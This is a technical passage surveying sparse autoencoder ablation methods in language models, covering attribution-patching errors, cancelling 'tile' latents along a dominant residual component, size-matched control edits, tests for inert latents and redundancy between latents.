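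Zhang and Wang measured the error of attribution patching on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, for 14 combinations of model and task. The average error was 42–69% of the range of true effects for factual recall and 7–44% for the other tasks. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its true effect but 27th by its estimated effect, which was too small by a factor of 4.4.

To find such cases, they divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the estimate. In the sigmoid example, this ratio is 0.306/0.106, or about 2.9. Among heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half had a ratio above 0.3, but only 36% of the estimates with a ratio above 0.3 were that wrong. They count two backward passes per head to compute the second-order term. For a single component, running the ablation therefore takes less compute.

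Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that many of attribution patching's errors on a given prompt have the same sign. They therefore measure the exact effects of a small, representative sample of components and shift the estimates for all unmeasured components by the sample's median error. They use the remaining exact measurements on the components with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, this reduced the average error by 17–26% compared with using all 256 on the neurons with the largest estimates.

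Errors also recur from prompt to prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Zhang and colleagues used this recurrence to correct the average effects of attention heads on factual recall, cutting the error by 75–79% without any exact measurements on the prompts under study. Learning a latent's usual error would probably take more prompts, because most latents are inactive on any given prompt. The correction for a single prompt would be easier to adapt, using a sample of the latents active on that prompt.

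## Large effects that do not mark an important concept

Ablating a latent may have a large effect even if the model doesn't rely on the concept the latent represents. Every ablation moves the residual stream by z_j d_j, and this shift may disrupt later layers whatever the concept is. Researchers often rank latents by ablation effect and study the top ones, assuming that the model relies on the concepts they represent. That assumption holds only if the ablation removes the concept and does nothing else.

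### The most damaging latents in GPT-2

Delisle and Tan tested the assumption on the middle layers of ten models by training autoencoders several times on the same data from different random starting weights. If a latent has a large effect because of something in the language model, a similar latent should appear in another training run. They ranked each dictionary's latents by how much zeroing each one in the reconstruction raised the cross-entropy loss. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a decoder direction from another run.

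In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 latents with the largest effects had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for 50 latents chosen at random. Matches were scarce only at the very top of the ranking. Among the 300 latents with the largest effects, 60% had a match, compared with 47% in the whole dictionary.

Removing one of GPT-2's top 50 latents raised the loss by 0.0966 nats on average, more than the 0.081-nat increase from splicing in the reconstruction.

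### How several latents share one direction

Massive activations cause this by making the residual stream vary mostly along one direction, its first principal component. In GPT-2, only about 1.4% of tokens have the enormous vectors responsible.

An autoencoder has to reconstruct the component well to get a low training error, but TopK doesn't favor using one latent over using many. On the tokens with enormous vectors, about 63 of GPT-2's 64 active latents had decoder directions that pointed at least slightly towards the component. Delisle and Tan call most of these latents tiles, because together they cover the component. Each tile points mainly in some other direction, but these other parts can cancel when the decoder adds the tiles.

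Two latents are enough to show the problem. Let v be a unit vector along the component and u a unit vector perpendicular to it. Suppose the residual stream is 100v and the dictionary has decoder directions d_1 = 0.2v + 0.98u and d_2 = 0.2v − 0.98u. If both latents have an activation of 250, each contributes 50v, and their contributions of 245u and −245u cancel, so the reconstruction is exactly 100v.

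| Latents removed | Vector that remains | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100v | 0 |
| Latent 1 | 50v − 245u | 250 |
| Both | 0 | 100 |

Removing one latent changes the vector two and a half times as much as removing both. Most of the change is along u, a direction in which the original vector had no component. Keeping the error term would not help, because the ablation would still subtract the same 250d_1.

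The example also explains why such latents don't recur. Another training run could replace u with any other direction at right angles to v and reconstruct the vector equally well. If the new direction is also at right angles to u, every latent from one run has a cosine similarity of only 0.04 with every latent from the other.

### Evidence for cancellation

Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 latent into the part along the principal component and the rest, and removed each part separately. In GPT-2, removing the 50 whole contributions one at a time had effects that summed to 4.83 nats. The sum was 4.71 nats when they removed only the parts outside the component, and 0.06 nats when they removed only the parts along it. Removing only the parts outside the component reproduced 88–100% of the damage in four of the most affected models, and 71–107% across all nine models tested.

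So most of the damage doesn't come from losing the dominant component. But this alone doesn't establish cancellation, because an ordinary latent unrelated to the component would also score close to 100%. The two Gemma-2 models, whose top latents do recur, scored 106% and 107%.

Delisle and Tan measured the cancellation directly, which is more convincing. They took the latents that leaned most towards the component, added up the squared lengths of their separate contributions outside it, and divided by the squared length of the combined contribution. Without cancellation, this ratio should be about 1, and it was 0.89–0.99 for random sets of latents. For the leaning latents, it was 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B and 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

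Joint ablation supports the same conclusion. When Delisle and Tan removed Qwen's top 50 latents one at a time, the parts outside the component accounted for 5.07 nats and the parts along it for 0.28. When they removed all 50 at once, the parts outside accounted for only 1.98 nats and the parts along it for 4.43. The offsetting parts were now removed together, so most of the damage came from losing the component itself.

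The language model depends on that component. Replacing it with its overall mean raised GPT-2's loss from 3.93 to 4.73 nats. But replacing it with its average value at each token position left the loss almost unchanged, so in GPT-2 the component carries hardly any useful information about the particular text. A tile in GPT-2 helps reconstruct this necessary component, but that doesn't make the tile a concept the model uses to predict the next word. Replacing the component with its average at each position raised Qwen's loss by 1.86 nats, so Qwen's component does more than mark position.

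### Models, training objectives and replacement values

The problem is worst in models where one component dominates. The table gives the share of latents that have a match in another run, for the whole dictionary and for the 50 latents with the largest effects. The last two columns give the average effect of removing one of the top 50 latents, before and after excluding latents that align with that component.

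| Model | Variance on the component | Matched, whole dictionary | Matched, top 50 | Mean effect, top 50 (nats) | Mean effect after exclusion (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 48% | 6% | 0.1101 | 0.0181 |
| GPT-2 | 97% | 47% | 5.5% | 0.0966 | 0.0130 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 66% | 39.5% | 0.0165 | 0.0070 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 63% | 6% | 0.0536 | 0.0064 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78% | 58% | 87% | 0.0159 | 0.0087 |
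| Gemma-2-9B | 70% | 58% | 92% | 0.0180 | 0.0152 |

In the two Gemma-2 models, latents with large effects are more reproducible than average. Reproducibility also depends on the layer. At the final layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the component accounts for only 11% of the variance, 96% of the top 50 latents had a match.

The training objective also matters. In the two-latent example the activations sum to 500, whereas a single latent pointing along v would need an activation of only 100. TopK limits how many latents fire but not how strongly, so it does not favor the single latent, whereas a penalty on the sum of the activations does. ReLU autoencoders trained with this penalty had matches for 95–100% of their top 50 latents in all eight models compared. BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU had much the same problem as TopK.

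Adding the penalty to TopK raised the share of matched latents in GPT-2's top 50 from 6.4% to 94.9% and changed sparsity and reconstruction error by less than 1%. But the number of leaning latents also rose, from 65 to 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. The penalty mostly made them reproducible. A match in a second run is therefore evidence that training reliably finds a latent, but the latent may still be a by-product of how the autoencoder divides up a large component.

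Changing the replacement value helps in some cases. When Delisle and Tan replaced activations with draws from all tokens, including zeros, only 4% of GPT-2's top 50 latents had a match. When they left zeros alone and redrew only the positive activations, 83% did. In Pythia-1.4B the figures were 0% and 27.5%. One likely reason is that a tile with a redrawn positive activation still fires, so part of the cancellation remains. The second method may therefore hide the problem by making a smaller edit.

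Estimating the effects from gradients doesn't avoid the problem either. In GPT-2, only 12.5% of the top 50 had a match when the ranking used activation times gradient, and 7% when it used integrated gradients.

### Two repairs

Delisle and Tan's more thorough repair, which they call bypass, is to train the autoencoder without the principal component and restore that component after decoding. They used it for their second Qwen autoencoder. In the models where top latents had been less reproducible than average, bypass raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%.

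For an existing dictionary, they drop from the ranking every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine similarity of at least 0.01 with the component. This excludes only 0.7–3.9% of the latents that fire, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 have a match. In GPT-2, the mean effect in the top 50 falls from 0.0966 to 0.0130 nats, close to the 0.0141 nats under bypass. The rule can also exclude latents whose rank is justified. Four of the ten dictionaries each contained a single latent almost parallel to the component, and these latents recurred in every run.

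In GPT-2, an even simpler remedy is to leave the first position out of the loss used for the ranking. This raised the share of matched latents from 5.5% to 70% without retraining. It is unlikely to work as well in a model such as Qwen, where the component still dominates at later positions.

Reproducibility is only useful if we can learn more about the model from the new top latents. To test this, Delisle and Tan chose five latents from each top 50 and replaced their activations with those from a sentence whose subject was singular instead of plural, or the reverse. They counted a success if the model switched between "is" and "are", but did not switch when the activations came from a sentence in which only a different noun had changed. With the original top 50, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. After the exclusion, it was 9%, 32% and 4%, so only Pythia-1.4B improved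 much. In Gemma-2-2B, it was about 65% with both rankings.

The original top latents were also harder to describe. One language model wrote a description of each latent, and another used the description to predict where the latent would fire. The predictions scored 0.47 for GPT-2's original top 100 and 0.75 for random latents, where 0.5 is chance. Bypass raised the score for the top 100 to 0.73. The gap was much smaller when the two language models swapped roles, with scores of 0.67 for the original top 100 and 0.71 for random latents.

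All these rankings come from autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained themselves on five million tokens. For public dictionaries, they measured only how well the reconstruction captures the variance outside the component. By that measure, Gemma Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries are usually much less affected, partly because of how their developers rescale the vectors before training.

### A latent that has to stay at its usual value

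A latent can recur in every training run and still have a large effect that is little evidence about its label. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides et al., 2026) studies PolarBERT, a transformer that reads light pulses recorded by IceCube, a neutrino detector in the Antarctic ice. The model summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and a small network called the direction head uses this vector to predict where the neutrino came from. The researchers trained a dictionary of 1,024 latents on these vectors.

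The average activation of latent 973 rises with the total amount of light in an event. Setting the latent to zero increased the error in the predicted direction by 15.0° on bright events and 10.9° on dim ones. These are large effects for one latent, since replacing the whole summary vector with its mean shifts the predicted direction by about 56°. Similar latents in three other training runs gave comparable results.

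Latent 973 is a poor measure of brightness for individual events, with a rank correlation of only 0.05 between its activation and the total light. Raising the activation also increased the error, which was lowest at the latent's natural value. These results weaken the case that the model uses brightness to work out direction. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues conclude that the latent helps keep the summary vector in a form the direction head can use, rather than signalling brightness to it.

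The V-shaped error curve is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because a head that read brightness from the latent would also make larger errors if the activation indicated too much or too little light. Cancellation would produce a V as well. In the two-latent example, doubling latent 1's activation leaves 245u in the vector, and removing it leaves −245u. The low correlation with brightness is a better reason to doubt the label. The damage does show that the direction head depends on this latent staying near its usual value.

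An output that can rise or fall is more informative than an error. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues trained a second head on the same summary vector to predict the size of the direction error. The head's prediction changed steadily, without reversing, as they increased the activation of latent 973.

A latent can be important for one head's output and have little effect on the other's, even though both are computed from the same vector. Latent 640, which fires on bright events with little noise, passed the tests of its label that latent 973 failed. Zeroing it raised the direction error by only 0.03°, about the same as removing unrelated latents, but it increased the error predicted by the second head by about a third.

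### Matched random removals

An effect is easier to interpret when compared with that of a similar edit unrelated to the concept. For each latent they tested, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues removed 20 others with similar firing rates as controls. They counted an effect on the second head as real only if it passed a minimum size and was at least two standard deviations from the controls' mean effect.

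The choice of controls can change the conclusion. Removing 194 latents associated with clean events lowered the direction error by 0.02°, while removing matched random sets of 194 raised it by 9.2° on average. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues explain that some control sets included latents that fire often and contribute heavily to the reconstruction. When ablating single latents, they could exclude any control that fires on more than 30% of events. But latent 973 fires on 41%, so that rule would leave it without a fair comparison.

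Control latents with the same firing rate as the ablated latent can still produce edits of a different size. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, uses ten control latents with a similar mean activation and decoder length, but even latents matched this way can be very different. A latent that fires on 1% of inputs at a strength of 10 has the same mean activation as one that fires on 10% at a strength of 1, but removing the first makes edits ten times as large where it fires. It is safer to match the size of the edit, the length of z_j d_j, on the tokens where the latent is active.

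Cho and colleagues compared each single-word latent with five random latents of similar strength, removed at the same positions. The random removals had almost no effect on the word's logit, so the size of the edit can't explain the effects of the single-word latents. This control mainly tests whether an effect is specific to the word, since a random latent is unlikely to change that word's logit. It would be less useful for judging a rise in the overall loss, which almost any disturbance can cause.

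A researcher can also replace the edit with an artificial one of the same size. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) did this for whole blocks of an image classifier. They replaced a block's output with its mean, which adds a vector Δ to the residual stream. For the control, they shuffled the entries of Δ before adding it, which keeps its length and position but removes its relation to what the block computed.

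Removing the block that seemed most important lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points on 50,000 images, while the shuffled edits lowered it by 1.29 points on average. This block had the largest effect because the edit was large and the network was sensitive at that point, which is enough to explain the drop without anything specific to the block's output. The same test can detect specific effects. In another image model, DeiT-Small, removing a layer's attention output lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled edits did.

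For a latent, the equivalent control is to add a vector of the same length as z_j d_j, but in a random direction, at the same tokens. This should expose the problem in the two-latent example, because a random edit of length 250 would also make the residual stream very different from the later layers' usual input. A control made of other latents could easily fail to expose it if none of them are tiles.

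Shuffling an edit can put large numbers into entries that are normally small, and in the first layer of DeiT-Small the shuffled edits caused a drop of 10.1 points, compared with 1.4 for the real ablation. To check for this problem, Kousar and Zia also flipped the signs of randomly chosen entries, which leaves every entry's size unchanged. A single random draw can also be misleading. For one block of a third model, the gap between the real and shuffled edits was 1.65 points with one shuffle but 0.32 points when averaged over ten.

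If an ablation does more damage than random edits of the same length, the direction of the edit matters. But the later layers may be unusually sensitive to that direction for reasons unrelated to the latent's label.

### A second dictionary and graded removal

Once a second sparse autoencoder has been trained, comparing its decoder directions with those of the first requires no further runs of the language model. A stricter test is to ablate the matched latent as well and compare the two effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* counts a match as successful only if the effects differ by at most half the size of the original latent's effect.

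Graded removal needs only one dictionary. The researcher multiplies the latent's activation by factors such as 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and by some above 1. If the latent represents plural subjects, the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" should fall as its activation falls and rise as its activation rises. If the loss gets worse in both directions and no output related to the label changes consistently, that would suggest that the latent mainly has to stay at its usual value. But a smooth curve doesn't rule out cancellation. In the two-latent example, removing a quarter of latent 1 leaves about 61 units of u uncancelled, removing half leaves about 123, and the disturbance grows steadily until the latent is gone.

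## Latents whose removal changes almost nothing

Ablating a latent often barely changes the output. Possible explanations include that the model doesn't use the latent, that the latent wasn't firing on the test prompts, or that it affects an output the researcher didn't measure.

### What counts as inert

A latent is inert if ablating it changes the output measure by no more than a stated threshold ε. For a set of prompts D and a replacement value r, the condition is

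average over x in D of |m(x with z_j set to r) − m(x)| ≤ ε.

Taking the absolute value keeps increases and decreases from cancelling. A latent can be inert for one choice of threshold, measure, prompts and replacement value but have a clear effect for another, so a claim that it is inert should state all four.

Thresholds vary widely between papers. Cho and colleagues use 0.1 for the logit of a latent's own word. Guo and colleagues use 0.001 standard deviations of the answer's log-probability when they count latents with negligible estimated effects.

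The share of latents that count as inert also depends on the measure. By Cho and colleagues' threshold, 30% of the single-word latents in Llama-3.1-8B were inert. They also converted the residual stream at the ablated layer directly into logits and ranked the tokens. For 98% of the same latents, the word's rank after the ablation stayed within twice its original value, so nearly all of them were inert by this second measure.

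### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Ablating a latent on a single prompt gives the exact effect on that prompt, apart from rounding error. Researchers need statistics only to generalise from the tested prompts to similar ones.

Suppose ablating a latent on 100 prompts raises a logit by 0.03 on average, with a standard error of 0.05. The 95% confidence interval, −0.07 to 0.13, includes zero, so the effect isn't significant, but it also includes effects larger than 0.1. A test on fewer prompts is less likely to find a significant effect, so a study that treats non-significant latents as inert will tend to count more latents as inert if it uses fewer prompts.

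In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the effect is large enough to matter. The researcher first states the smallest effect that would matter, say 0.1, and then tests whether the data rule out effects of 0.1 or more in either direction. At the 5% level, they do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.1 and 0.1. Here it runs from −0.05 to 0.11, so the data don't rule out an effect of +0.1 or more. With 400 prompts and the same average, the interval would run from −0.01 to 0.07, and the researcher could conclude that the average effect is smaller than 0.1. With 40,000 prompts, the average effect would be statistically significant but too small to matter. Because positive and negative effects can cancel, the researcher should also report the average absolute effect or the share of prompts on which the effect exceeds the threshold.

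*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* treats two sets of latents, the 50 most active and 50 random ones, as equivalent without testing for equivalence. Removing the most active latents lowered accuracy on Sudoku cells by 3.63 percentage points, compared with 3.40 for the random latents (p = 0.43). On mazes, the share of valid paths fell by 2.99 and 3.35 points, respectively (p = 0.18). If the p-values come from ordinary paired tests, the 90% intervals include gaps of up to about 0.7 points on Sudoku and 0.8 on mazes, a fifth to a quarter of the effects. These results would support equivalence if the study had set one point as the smallest gap that matters, but not if it had set half a point.

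In a version of the model trained by a different method, ablating one set lowered Sudoku accuracy by 29.64 points and ablating the other lowered it by 29.63. This is much better evidence that the two ablations do equal harm, but the harm may not come from removing the latents. The procedure decodes the edited activations and compares the result with a run without any intervention. If that run uses the original model and the procedure leaves out the error term, both figures include the accuracy lost by replacing the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The figures would then be this close even if removing the latents had no effect. Running the model with the unedited reconstruction would show how much of the drop comes from the replacement.

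### Five explanations for a null result

Each explanation calls for a different check.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The latent never fires where the researcher tested it | Record its activation at every position |
| It fires, but later layers barely respond to its direction | Make larger edits along the direction, and compare them with edits of the same length in other directions |
| The ablation changes an output that the researcher didn't measure | Compare all the logits at the ablated position and every later one |
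| Another latent or the error term carries the same information | Remove both together |
| Later layers offset the loss | Hold the later layers at their original values and measure the direct effect |

The first check takes the least compute, since it needs only the activations from an ordinary run. The last two need additional ablations or control over later layers.

### The latent never fires

Zeroing an activation that is already zero changes nothing, so it doesn't show what the latent does when it fires. For example, many of the latents that Guo and colleagues selected never fire at the final token, so ablating them only at that token would make them seem to have no effect.

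In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Mohamed Bal studied such cases in a toy model with known features. The model was trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then recover them, but it learned to represent only 22 and dropped the other 10. Bal trained two TopK autoencoders on the compressed vectors, each with 128 latents. The good one allowed 4 latents to fire at a time, while the degraded one allowed 13, more than the number of dimensions.

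For each of the 22 features, Bal found the latent whose decoder direction had the largest absolute cosine similarity to the feature's direction. Bal then presented the feature alone in 500 samples and zeroed the latent. In the degraded dictionary, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in those samples, so ablating them had exactly zero effect. In the good dictionary, 2 of 22 never fired. Bal calls these latents causally inert, a narrower use of the term than the definition above. If a latent never fires in 500 samples, its firing rate is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence.

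Bal's abstract presents 77% (17 of 22) as the share of inert matches among features that pass the usual recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but the rest of the paper doesn't support this. Degraded dictionaries of this kind recovered only about 11% of the features by that test, and the one inert match that Bal names as passing had a similarity of 0.92. The 77% is therefore a share of all the best matches, including poor ones, and it is unsurprising that a poorly matched latent is inert.

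Bal later retrained both autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure and counted only matches that passed the test. Bal also audited a public dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

| Dictionary | Features that passed | Latents that never fired |
|---|---|---|
| Toy model, good | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Toy model, degraded | 18 of 22 | 3 |
| Toy model, degraded, run on Windows | 19 of 22 | 4 |
| GPT-2 small | 7 of 83 | 1 |

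When the degraded dictionary was retrained, its share fell from 77% to 17%, or 21% on Windows. Bal reads this as the same qualitative finding with different counts. But the retrained dictionary recovered far more features, so it was much less degraded, and neither percentage is a good estimate of how often this happens in general.

The GPT-2 result is even weaker. The features of a real model aren't known, so Bal wrote eight prompts about each of 83 concepts and eight that were not about the concept, and used the difference between the two sets' average vectors at the final token as the concept's direction. Bal also lowered the required similarity to 0.5. One of seven latents was silent, which is compatible with a true rate of silent latents anywhere from under 1% to 58%. That latent was silent at the final token of eight prompts, but it could still fire on up to 31% of similar prompts.

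### Latents that can steer but not be ablated

Both silent latents in the good dictionary had cosine similarities above 0.999 with their features. They were silent because the toy model stores some pairs of features, such as features 1 and 8, in opposite directions along one line. Latent 78 points along feature 1 and fires on every sample of it, and ablating it on those samples changes feature 1's output 535 times as much as the other features' outputs on average. Latent 78 never fires on samples of feature 8, so it is inert only on prompts that contain feature 8 alone.

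Suppose feature 1 points along (1, 0) and feature 8 along (−1, 0). A latent has decoder direction (1, 0) and activation ReLU(x), where x is the first entry of the vector. When feature 8 is present with strength 0.6, the vector is (−0.6, 0). The latent's activation is then ReLU(−0.6) = 0, so zeroing it changes nothing. But if a researcher sets the activation to −1, the decoder adds (−1, 0) and the output for feature 8 rises.

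When Bal set latent 78 to a negative value in this way, feature 8's output rose 310 times as much as the other outputs moved on average. In all five such cases across the two dictionaries, ablation had no effect, but steering moved the intended feature's output 143 to 310 times as much as the other outputs on average. Bal concludes that a latent can be useful for steering a feature even when it is useless for monitoring it.

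The steering result is about the latent's direction rather than the latent itself, because the encoder can never give the latent a negative activation. Part of the puzzle also comes from ignoring the sign of the similarity. With the sign included, latent 78's similarity to feature 8 is about −1, which would not count as a match. Latent 78 can't help reconstruct feature 8, so other latents must do so if the autoencoder reconstructs that feature well. The matching procedure may have picked the wrong latent.

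A latent can also stay silent because its value falls just short of the k largest, which are the only ones TopK keeps. On Windows, the fourth silent match in the degraded dictionary had a similarity of 0.924 and no opposite partner. It was close enough to the cutoffs that rounding differences between software builds changed the count. To identify such cases, a researcher can check how far the latent's encoder output before TopK is from the k largest values.

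### The latent fires, but later layers barely respond

Removing a firing latent can change almost nothing because the latent contributes too little to the residual stream or because later layers are insensitive to its direction. Testing larger pushes along d_j helps distinguish these cases. If a larger push has a clear effect, the latent's contribution was too small to matter on those prompts. If pushes as large as other latents' contributions also do nothing, the direction probably has little influence there.

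*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) comes close to a controlled comparison. From each sampled layer, it takes 100 latents that met three criteria for a coherent meaning in terms of tokens. It pairs each with a latent that met none of the criteria but fired at the same position in the same prompt. The decoder directions in a pair differ in length by at most 5%. Removing the meaningful latents gave a median KL divergence of 0.02 to 0.38, depending on the layer, compared with 0.0001 to 0.005 for their partners. The smaller range corresponds to typical logit changes of about 0.01 to 0.1.

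The pairs aren't matched on activation, however, so if the meaningless latents fire more weakly, part of the gap would come from smaller edits.

The same problem affects a larger experiment with sets of latents. In *Beyond Input Activations*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced GradSAE, which ranks latents by activation times gradient, averaged over the tokens of a prompt. They tested it on reading-comprehension questions that Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had answered correctly, zeroing the highest- or lowest-ranked latents at every token and running the model on the reconstruction without the error term. For comparison, they repeated this with latents ranked by average activation alone. The table gives the share of answers that still matched exactly.

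| Latents removed | Highest, GradSAE | Lowest, GradSAE | Highest, activation | Lowest, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 100% | 94.8% | 100% |
| 10 | 51.2% | 98.1% | 91.8% | 98.5% |
| 30 | 37.8% | 98.1% | 75.4% | 98.5% |
| Half the number active on the last token | 30.6% | 98.2% | 53.4% | 98.4% |

The columns for the highest-ranked latents show that gradients help find latents that matter, but the columns for the lowest-ranked latents are less informative. Removing 30 of the lowest-ranked latents did no more harm than removing 10, so the additional latents had no effect on this measure. But removing the latents with the lowest average activation did just as little harm, and those latents contribute very little anyway. A latent that fires weakly on one token of a long passage would rank near the bottom of both lists. The experiment therefore confirms that many active latents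 are dispensable for these answers, but it doesn't show whether that is because they contribute little or because later layers don't respond to what they contribute.

### Latents that a probe reads

Tiwari and colleagues chose latents by their relation to a probe, and some made large contributions that the model used only a little. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied True or False. A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 could distinguish true from false statements almost perfectly.

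They ranked the 16,384 latents by how closely each decoder direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by the average size of the gradient of the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Only 2 latents were in the top 16 of both rankings. They then ablated sets of latents while keeping the error term. Ablating 16 latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers, and ablating 54 flipped 27%. Ablating latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and ablating random latents flipped 1%.

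A second comparison used 16 latents in every set. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

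Ablating the latents most aligned with the probe removed 13.9% of the residual stream's length, compared with 5.7% for the latents high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. A large contribution to the residual stream that a probe can detect may therefore have a modest effect on behaviour.

Removing these latents still flipped several times as many answers as removing random ones. The top row also complicates the contrast between what the probe reads and what the model uses, because removing that set changed the probe's output most and also flipped the most answers, nearly as many as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%). Tiwari and colleagues chose the set by training a mask to reproduce the probe's output from as few latents as possible, taking into account how strongly each latent fires. Much of the alignment ranking's weakness therefore comes from ignoring activations.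 The gradient ranking ignores them too, which may explain why its top latents did so little.

### Training dictionaries on the output

If ordinary training produces latents that later layers barely respond to, one remedy is to change the autoencoder's training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) replaced the usual reconstruction objective. They inserted the autoencoder's reconstruction into the language model, ran the remaining layers, and trained the autoencoder to reduce the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the original ones. They kept the language model's weights fixed and retained the sparsity penalty.

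At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, an ordinary dictionary that raised the loss by 0.145 nats when spliced into the model had 69 latents active on an average token. An end-to-end dictionary that raised the loss by almost the same amount had 28. So a large part of what the ordinary dictionary represents contributes little to the model's predictions. The comparison doesn't identify which latents contribute little or show that any single latent has no effect.

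An autoencoder trained only on the output could produce the right predictions through unusual computations in the later layers. This may have happened, since its reconstructions led to much larger errors in later layers and a second training run found quite different latents. Braun and colleagues therefore tried a version that also penalises differences from the original vectors at every later layer. It needed 37 latents per token to keep the loss increase from splicing in its reconstructions to 0.125 nats, and its latents recurred between runs. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary training.

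Braun and colleagues also found a direction that the ordinary dictionary represented in detail although the model hardly used it. At layer 10, the ordinary dictionary had a cluster of 593 latents pointing away from the residual stream's first principal component. The version with the additional penalty had only 2 latents in that cluster. When they replaced the component at every position except the first with its value from another text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 components.

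The 593 latents may still have individual effects, because the experiment changed only one component of the residual stream and each latent also points in other directions. In Delisle and Tan's experiments on GPT-2, most of the damage from latents that leaned towards the dominant component came through their parts in those other directions.

End-to-end training also makes ablation a less independent test, because training has already selected the latents for their influence on the output. The objective doesn't guarantee that each latent matters on its own, because it rewards the predictions that all the latents produce together.

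### The output that changed was not measured

Ablating latent 640 in the neutrino model had almost no effect on the predicted direction but a clear effect on the predicted error. Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern for single-word latents in Gemma-3-1B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. Ablating these latents significantly lowered the logits of their own words in only 9 of 26 layers, but in 24 layers it significantly changed the logits read directly from the residual stream at one or more later layers. Most of the layers where ablation did not significantly lower the words' own logits therefore still contained latents with measurable effects on later layers.

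A coarse measure can miss a change in the output being studied. Tiwari and colleagues counted an answer as flipped only if the model's preference switched between "True" and "False". Ablating the 16 latents high on both rankings flipped no answers in two of their twelve categories of statement, but the logit difference could still have changed a lot. The model's original preference may have been too strong for a small edit to reverse.

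Opposing effects can also make a large set of latents look less important than a small one. Removing 96 of the latents that ranked high on both lists flipped 31% of answers, but removing all 126 flipped only 10%. The other 30 pushed the answer in the opposite direction, so removing them undid much of the change.

Measuring KL divergence over the whole vocabulary, at the ablated position and every later one, avoids having to guess which tokens the ablation will affect. But KL divergence gives little weight to unlikely tokens. If a token has a probability of 0.0001 and ablation lowers its logit by 2, while the other logits stay the same, the KL divergence is only about 0.0001. A latent for a rare word could therefore appear inert on prompts where the word is unlikely. Two additions help: recording the largest change in any logit, after removing shifts common to all of them, and including prompts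 where the word is a plausible continuation.

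## Redundancy: latents that matter only together

Two latents are redundant for an output if either can supply the information it depends on. Ablating one changes the output little, because the other was already supplying that information and doesn't have to change. In self-repair, a later component changes its activity after the ablation and compensates for it. Redundancy and self-repair both leave the output nearly intact, so a researcher has to compare the other components' activity before and after the ablation to tell them apart. The usual procedure holds the other latents in the same layer at their original activations, so those latents can be redundant with the ablated one but can't compensate by changing.

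### Single and joint effects

Suppose two latents both have an activation of 1. The table gives the effects of zeroing them for three possible outputs.

| Output | Remove latent 1 | Remove latent 2 | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z_1 + z_2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| max(z_1, z_2) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| min(z_1, z_2) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If the output is the maximum of the two latents, removing either one alone has no effect, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that both are inert, even though removing both lowers the output by 1. If the output is the minimum, removing either latent lowers it by 1, and so does removing both. Adding the single effects therefore underestimates the joint effect for the maximum (0 instead of 1) and overestimates it for the minimum (2 instead of 1).

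The last column is the interaction term, the joint effect minus the two single effects. Written out, it is

I = m(0, 0) − m(z_1, 0) − m(0, z_2) + m(z_1, z_2).

When the latents raise the output, a negative interaction I indicates redundancy, and a positive one suggests that the model needs both latents. For small edits that keep the error term, I is approximately z_1 z_2 d_1ᵀKd_2, where K is again the matrix of second derivatives of the output measure. Halving both activations therefore reduces the interaction to about a quarter, but reduces the effect of ablating each latent alone only to about half.

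Restoring one latent while the others stay ablated can reveal redundancy that ablating one latent at a time misses. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares an OR gate, which behaves like the maximum of its inputs, with an AND gate, which behaves like the minimum. Removing one input of the OR gate does nothing, but restoring one input when both are missing brings the output back. For the AND gate, removing either input changes the output, but restoring only one when both are missing has no effect.

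Redundancy also limits what we can learn from a circuit's faithfulness score. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) points out that a circuit needs only one input of each OR gate to reproduce the model's output. It can therefore score perfectly and still omit a latent that would have worked equally well.

### How one concept ends up in several latents

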